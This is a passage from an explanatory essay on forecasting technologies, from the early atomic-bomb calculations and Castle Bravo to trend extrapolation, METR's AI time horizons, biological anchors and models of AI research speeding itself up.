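| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 0.6 kg |
| British government's MAUD committee, 1941 | 9 kg (most likely) to 43 kg (pessimistic) |
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1941 | 2–100 kg |
| Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, 1943 | 60 kg |
| Modern value | 46 kg |

Some of this was luck. Chadwick found that errors in the Los Alamos inputs partly cancelled out, and that the inputs Oppenheimer listed should have given 77 kg. But the formula was good, since it gives 55 kg with modern data.

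In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed judges that the analysis was fundamentally sound even though its estimate of the critical mass was far too low. That seems fair, because the conclusion didn't depend on the exact number, and an aircraft can carry a bomb containing 46 kg of uranium. But if the real figure had been 46 tonnes, the bomb would have been impractical, and the memorandum would have looked just as convincing in 1940. The reliability of an argument that something is possible therefore depends on how much error its conclusion can tolerate.

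The memorandum also left out plutonium, which scientists first produced in December 1940 and which fuelled the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The omission didn't affect its conclusion, because one workable route to a bomb was enough.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During World War II, Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction that would spread around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. They concluded it wouldn't happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

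Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up an argument the following year in Los Alamos National Laboratory report LA-602. It isn't clear how closely this argument matches the wartime reasoning. The most dangerous reaction they identified was between two nitrogen nuclei. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. The main loss comes from hot electrons radiating energy, which the surrounding air is too transparent to trap.

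The three physicists compared the gains and losses at different temperatures. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they deliberately chose a value that exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but heating enough air to the most worrying temperatures would have taken much larger bombs than anyone was then considering.

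Because they were arguing that something was impossible, they had to have thought of every way the reaction could spread. They acknowledged this at the end of the report, where they mention a "distant possibility" of some less simple kind of burning and recommend more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if the oceans contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb released the energy of 20 million megatons of TNT.

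### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos made a similar calculation for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers' best guess for its yield was 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times the best guess.

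The designers had left out a reaction. They expected the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the lithium-7 to do almost nothing. But most of the lithium was lithium-7, and the fast neutrons from fusion broke it into helium and more tritium, which caused more fusion than the designers had calculated.

The fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in *Castle Bravo* that about 665 islanders received excessive doses. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

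The range of 4 to 8 megatons presumably covered the designers' uncertainty about the reactions in their model, but it couldn't cover a reaction they had left out. Calculating the included reactions more precisely would not have fixed this model error. Frisch and Peierls got an input badly wrong, which is easier to fix because a reader can see the number 10 in their calculation and check it against measurements.

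### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Bravo as an example of model failure. They argue that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation is sound. To get the overall probability of an event *X*, one also has to consider what happens if the argument is unsound:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | sound) × P(sound) + P(*X* | unsound) × P(unsound)

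Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's authors refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the overall risk would still be about one in a million.

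A second argument would help much more, provided it doesn't share the flaws of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the overall risk falls to about two in a billion.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which put one risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the argument, which relied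 partly on the Earth's survival so far. People would observe that they had survived whether such disasters were common or rare.

The formula doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When the two researchers corrected the collider analysis, they still found an extremely small risk. Similarly, LA-602 could have contained a mistake without the atmosphere being flammable, especially since it exaggerated the danger at each step.

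For more likely events, a small chance that the model is flawed makes little difference to the estimate, but that chance is rarely small for a model of a technology's future. Suppose such a model gives a 90% probability that a technology will arrive by 2035. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the model's structure is wrong, and who would give 40% if it were, should give an overall probability of 75%.

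### Drexler and Smalley

Physics settled much less about another proposed technology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that machines the size of large molecules, which he called *assemblers*, could build things by placing reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. Large numbers of assemblers could make strong, precise products cheaply, including more assemblers.

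Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, replied in a 2001 magazine article that such machines could not work. During a chemical reaction, he wrote, between 5 and 15 atoms near the reaction site affect one another. An assembler would need a "finger" to control each of them, but the fingers wouldn't fit because they are made of atoms too. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were moving.

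Drexler and several colleagues answered that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. His design would bring whole molecules together and let them react through ordinary chemistry. They pointed out that ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they build proteins by joining amino acids in a programmed order.

In an exchange of letters with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said that ribosomes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead, since pushing two molecules together doesn't ensure the desired reaction. Drexler replied that machines could guide reactions without water or enzymes, and referred him to the calculations in *Nanosystems*.

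Smalley's original objection failed for the same reason as Rutherford's. He had ruled out one design, but Drexler was proposing another. The ribosome, though, shows only that one kind of molecular machine can make one kind of product. To prove his case, Drexler also had to show that a wide range of reactions would work reliably. If one step in a million goes wrong and nothing corrects it, an object that takes a million steps will come out perfect about 37% of the time, and one that takes ten million steps about once in 22,000 attempts.

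Frisch and Peierls could describe their bomb with a few average quantities because it depended on one reaction repeated an enormous number of times. By contrast, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of products of systems like Drexler's.

Researchers have since built parts of what Drexler described. In 2003 a team in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to mechanically remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moved along a track and joined amino acids in a set order. The molecule took hours to make each bond, whereas a ribosome makes several per second. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler. This is weak evidence against Drexler, because few groups have tried to build one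 and his argument never implied that one would exist by now.

### From possibility to a date

By October 1941 James Chadwick was telling American visitors that there was a 99% chance of producing an explosion if pure uranium-235 were available. The physics supported this estimate, but the date of an explosion depended on whether anyone would make the uranium-235, and how quickly.

Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of fairly pure uranium-235 a day, which was the closest their memorandum came to a schedule. At that rate, the 1 kg they suggested for a bomb would take 10 days, but 46 kg would take 15 months, so their mistake about quantity would also have led them to underestimate the time needed. They didn't estimate how long the plant would take to build. In the non-technical part of the memorandum, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, they said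 they couldn't give a reliable estimate of the cost.

The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949 and Britain in 1952, although all three relied on the same physics. Priorities explain part of the difference in timing. *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that the Soviet project lost priority after Germany invaded in 1941, until Stalin ordered a rapid expansion in 1945. In Germany, according to *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025), Werner Heisenberg concentrated on reactors and apparently didn't calculate the critical mass of a bomb until August 1945, when he largely reproduced the Los Alamos method within days of learning about Hiroshima.

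A forecaster in 1940 who fully accepted the memorandum could therefore have ruled out "never", but would have needed other evidence to choose between 1945 and 1960, such as how much governments would spend and how fast engineers could work out how to separate uranium. Models that produce dates fill this gap by extrapolating past trends or simulating how the work will proceed.

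## Models based on trends and base rates

The simplest models that produce a date use historical data and no physics. Some extend a trend that people have measured for years, such as the cost of a solar panel. Others start from the number of years people have tried and failed to build something.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aircraft fell by a fixed share every time cumulative output doubled. *Wright's law* applies this to other products:

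cost = *a* × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is the number of units ever made, *a* is the cost of the first one, and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−*b*) is 0.8, which makes *b* about 0.32. Suppose a company has made 1,000 units and the latest one cost $100. After three doublings, it will have made 8,000 units, and the latest one will cost about $51 ($100 × 0.8³). The next 20% cut will take another 8,000 units.

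*Moore's law* originally said that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. In its general form, cost falls by a fixed share each year:

cost after *t* years = cost today × *e*^(*μt*)

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimate *μ* at −0.10 for solar modules, a fall in cost of just under 10% a year.

Wright's law and Moore's law often give the same forecast. If cumulative output doubles every two years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is also a fall of about 11% a year. But if a government programme makes output double every year, Wright's law predicts a 20% fall each year, while Moore's law still predicts 11%. It is hard to tell from past data which would be right, because the output of most technologies has grown fairly steadily. Cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs may be causing some of the growth in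 output.

### How well the laws have done

In a *backtest*, researchers make a forecast from the data available at some past date and compare it with what happened. Bela Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws this way in 2013, using data on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. According to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast (the square root of the error in log cost rose by about 2.5% a year). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

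Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They estimated trends from six years of data at a time and extended them by up to 20 years, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. In their simplest model, the expected squared error (in log cost) is roughly proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, which matters more the further one extends it. With *m* at 5, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead. The real errors grew in this way too, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest model implied, because good years tend to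 follow good years.

After correcting for this, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their formula gives a central estimate of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to more than $1. They estimated about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

These tests probably overstate the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving, but someone forecasting partway through wouldn't have known which ones to leave out.

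Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used methods backtested on more than 50 technologies to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. These forecasts give the cost if people build a certain amount of each technology. The researchers concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save many trillions of dollars. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which forecasts from both models and experts tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

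Both laws apply only to products that somebody already makes. Without a first unit, there is no cost to reduce and no output to double, so forecasters could not have fitted either law to the atomic bomb in 1940 and cannot fit them to AGI now. They can apply the laws to an ingredient, such as computing power, but then have to estimate separately how much of it the technology will need.

### Laplace's rule

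A forecaster can use the number of failed attempts to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning applies to a run of failures.

Assume that each year has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that at the start every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. For any given *p*, the chance of seeing *N* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so a long run of failures makes high values of *p* very implausible. Weighting each value of *p* by how well it fits the record gives the chance of success in the next year:

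∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*N* d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)^*N* d*p* = 1/(*N* + 2)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) applied this to AGI, which it defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. AI research is usually dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failure, there were 65 failures, and the chance of another is 66/67 in 2021, 67/68 in 2022 and so on, up to 81/82 in 2036. Multiplying these gives a 66/82 chance of no AGI by the end of 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is about 20%.

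Davidson considered this much too high. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving that year. If they had counted trials in months instead of years, that chance would have been 92%.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution was to choose a more believable starting point. In the version he favoured, if the first trial has a 1 in *X* chance of success, the chance after *N* failures is 1 in *X* + *N*. The chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is then

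*k* / (*X* + *N* + *k* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. Davidson's central choice for *X* is 300, which gives a probability of 16/380, or about 4%, that AGI arrives between 2021 and 2036. Setting *X* to 300 implies that someone in 1956 would have given roughly even odds to AGI arriving within 300 years.

He chose a range of 100 to 1,000 for *X* by considering several reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and developments that transform work and society. The choice of *X* is therefore still subject to the reference class problem, and it affects the answer more than any other input.

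By comparison, the 65 years without AGI hardly matter, since they lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365. Davidson concludes that the lack of success is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Someone who uses his framework and gets much less than a 5% chance by then must have started out expecting AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

A trial can be a year, or it can be a fixed percentage increase in the total amount of AI research done so far or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain a large share of all the trials since 1956. His table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for low, central and high first-trial probabilities, and for a high one with trials counted only from 2000.

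| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. To reach it, he gave equal starting weights to the three kinds of trial and a 10% weight to AGI being impossible. He acknowledged that he set these weights by intuition.

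A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless, because AI research has no clear "first trial" and the odds of a first trial don't help predict later ones. Davidson had argued in his report that the trials are a way to produce a reasonable spread of probability over the total effort AGI will take, and needn't be real. That answers the objection about trials, but the spread is only as good as the judgement used to choose the 300.

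The method also leaves out nearly everything people have learned about AI. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was told once a year only how much had gone into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the version that counts years gives it a 10/380, or 2.6%, chance of arriving in the next ten. ChatGPT and everything that followed it would count only as part of six more years without AGI. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point that could be changed by other evidence, and a great deal is now available.

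### METR's time horizon

To extrapolate from what AI can do, a forecaster needs a measure that works for both weak and strong systems. Most tests don't stay useful long enough to provide one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon get nearly everything right, and scores on the harder replacement aren't comparable with scores on the old test.

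METR uses human working time as a common scale. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

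A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works, as people often assume. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do half of everything a person does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can check the answers automatically. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project.

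The first paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave almost the same figure for the whole period but much faster growth in recent years. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The table shows when the horizon would reach a month (167 hours) or a year (2,000 hours) of work if it grew from there at each rate.

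| Trend measured since | Doubling time | A month of work | A year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | end of 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | early 2027 | end of 2027 |

The choice of start date moves the last column by two and a half years. Recent data are more relevant if the trend has changed, but there are fewer of them. If the trend hasn't changed, Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that extrapolating five years ahead from two years of data gives about twice the squared error of using seven.

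### Running out of hard tasks

By early 2026 METR was having trouble measuring the strongest models. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, it needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. The January suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26.

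Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, but Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the January estimate of the doubling time since 2024, that interval covers almost a year of progress. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

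METR then began to use other measures, including the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model, a task on which people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a version of the same training task and a test of conceptual reasoning.

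On 20 November METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

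### What the trend measures

Changing the tasks can change the trend even when the models stay the same. In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because early estimates fell and recent ones rose, progress since 2023 looked about 20% faster.

Equal multiples on the scale may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through most of this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so trends fitted through those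 years are probably too steep.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that AI capability has no scale like temperature's, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If he is right, "AI is improving exponentially" is a claim about a particular test. Forecasters can still extrapolate scores on that test, but they have to explain separately why a future score would matter.

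Records of real work can also give conflicting impressions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, the success rate was about 10 points lower on the tasks that were twice as long, so a rise of 22 or 23 points corresponds to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months. That is close to METR's recent pace and much faster than the growth Naam found at 80% success. However, success rates were lower than on METR's tests, and in October OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

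### From a trend to a transformation

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not give the date of a transformative technology, because nobody knows what horizon is enough. In the table, requiring a year of work instead of a month adds 10 months at the fastest rate and almost two years at the slowest. Requiring projects that take a person a whole career adds about five more doublings. Someone who thinks the obstacle is judgement, or working with other people, may not accept any horizon on METR's tasks as enough. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

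People who use the trend mostly accept these problems but doubt that the alternatives are better. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR compared several curves on the data up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR doesn't use an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and until it slows the data can't show where the curve would level off.

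Expert forecasts can lag behind the trend. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster at METR reviewed her software engineering predictions for the whole of 2026. After a month, they already seemed "much too conservative".

This is a good defence of using the trend to predict next year's time horizon. Farmer and Lafond's tests also support doing so, because their simple rule worked reasonably well without any information about why each technology was improving. But the tests covered only costs, over at most 20 years, for technologies whose costs had fallen. They provide much less support for extrapolating from a horizon of hours to one of years, and none for any particular view of what would happen once the horizon was that long.

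Choosing between doubling times of 89 and 196 days is also hard without knowing why progress sped up. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing power. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's November report on Anthropic attributed about 80% of the company's more recent speed-up, with great uncertainty, to the use of AI in its own research. METR also warned that progress in the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow. If companies are running out of room to expand reinforcement learning, growth should slow down, but if AI is speeding up AI research, the doubling time could be even shorter than 89 days.

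## Models that simulate how a technology develops

Because AI may be changing the pace of its own development, some forecasters model the process behind the trend. They write equations for how money, computing power and research effort produce more capable AI, choose a value for each quantity, and run the equations forward until the simulated AI reaches a milestone.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It estimates when a developer will be able to afford to train a transformative AI model. The computing needed for training falls as researchers find better algorithms, and the computing a developer can buy rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The forecast date is when a developer can first buy as much computing as training needs.

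Researchers measure the computing used to train a model in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take, so Cotra asked how much computing had gone into "training" the human brain. She considered six answers, which Epoch AI summarises along with the weight she gave each.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
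|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same network, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
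| Evolution | All the computing done by animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Unlike METR's time horizon, "horizon" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Cotra called the horizon length one of her biggest uncertainties. The evolution anchor assumes about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency.

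The highest median is ten trillion times the lowest. But if the effective compute available for training grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes only 23 years to grow by that much.

For the other curve, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050. She also published conservative assumptions, which gave a median of 2090, and aggressive ones, which gave 2040.

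### One wrong growth rate

By 2026 most forecasters in this debate expected AGI well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the difference between these forecasts and Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast to a single input. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Combined with smaller errors, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

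Cotra based her estimate mainly on a paper about image recognition. The computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, but she assumed a slower rate because nobody could yet optimise algorithms directly for a transformative task. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image system had become easy. She had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this input.

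A stripped-down version of the model shows how much it matters. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ takes 21 years at 3.6-fold growth, which gives 2041. If algorithmic progress alone rises from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, the same journey takes a little over 12 years and ends around 2032. (Cotra's own median was later because she expected growth to slow and gave some weight to higher anchors.)

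The blogger nostalgebraist had complained early on that this complicated model depended on one or two numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, objected that Cotra used single values for important inputs where she should have used ranges. That made her distribution too narrow, with less than a 10% chance given to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

### Setting a limit or choosing a date

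Yudkowsky thought the exercise would have failed even with the right growth rates. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imagined 1988 conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used the brain's computing power to forecast human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that evolution and engineers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but AI didn't arrive as soon as computers could use that much power. He also expected someone to invent a better way of building AI before anyone could afford the brute-force way.

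Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered critics of the method in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* and in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the weaknesses they had found, but said the method was useful for setting limits on when AI will arrive. He reasoned that training one enormous model by trial and error is a wasteful way to build AI, so if it becomes affordable by a certain date, AI will probably have arrived by then. A better method would only bring the arrival forward.

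Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. He wrote that because people don't know how to build AI, they might need more computing than evolution used, so the date might not be a reliable upper limit either. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new method has yet replaced the one Cotra had in mind, and progress has been smooth and measurable, as she assumed. But Yudkowsky was apparently right that 2050 was too late.

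Karnofsky's defence is sound, since an upper limit of 2050 is compatible with AI arriving in 2030. But an upper limit is much less useful than a date, because it gives people a reason to take the technology seriously this century without helping them decide whether to prepare for 2030 or 2045.

### When research speeds itself up

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) extends Cotra's model, in which people do all the research, by having AI do some of it. Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the computing needed for AGI and divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. He then estimated how much more effective compute it would take to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them. In the model, automating some tasks speeds up research, so the rest are automated sooner.

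The core of such models is an equation from the economist Charles Jones. In simplified form, software improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *β* is above zero, a research team of fixed size makes slower and slower percentage gains.

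Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), which means it rises as *A* grows if *λ* is larger than *β* and falls if *β* is larger.

For example, if *λ* is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months when *β* is 0.3, but about 17 and 24 months when *β* is 1.3. Efficiency gains could therefore slow down even if AI fully automates its own research.

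Before full automation, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that automated tasks take no time and people divide their time among the rest. If AI does half the tasks, research labour becomes twice as productive. At 90% it becomes 10 times as productive, and at 99%, 100 times. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises productivity far more than automating the early ones. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so extra AI labour speeds up research by less than these figures suggest.

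Davidson's model originally gave a date of 2040 for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Astral Codex Ten puts the original date at 2043 and says that adding the feedback had made Cotra's date 10 years earlier. In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model and got 2030. The newer data therefore moved the date by 10 to 13 years, at least as much as adding the feedback had.

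### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their model it would if the product of three quantities were above 1:

return on research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

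The return on research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Both had been roughly tripling each year, so the paper sets the return at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimates the effect of better algorithms on that score at 6.5. The remaining quantity, the gain in AI research productivity from each extra point on the index, therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

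Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback was not yet sustaining itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

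The conclusion is sensitive to the numbers chosen. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold each year. If only that number changes, the return on research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9%. Research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would push the threshold back up. Two of the nine economists, in a note for METR (2026), call their choice of numbers "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

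Feedback that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress. At 9% a point, the product of the three quantities is 0.56. If a company permanently adds 10% to its research effort, the resulting AI eventually adds another 5.6%, which leads to a further 3.2%, and so on, for a total of about 23%.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 1,000 times cheaper cuts the total cost by only about half, and the other process then limits further savings. Or AI might get much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at anything else. Work inside AI companies would then accelerate, with much less effect on the wider economy. But better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips, which could sustain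 an acceleration that better software alone could not.

### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

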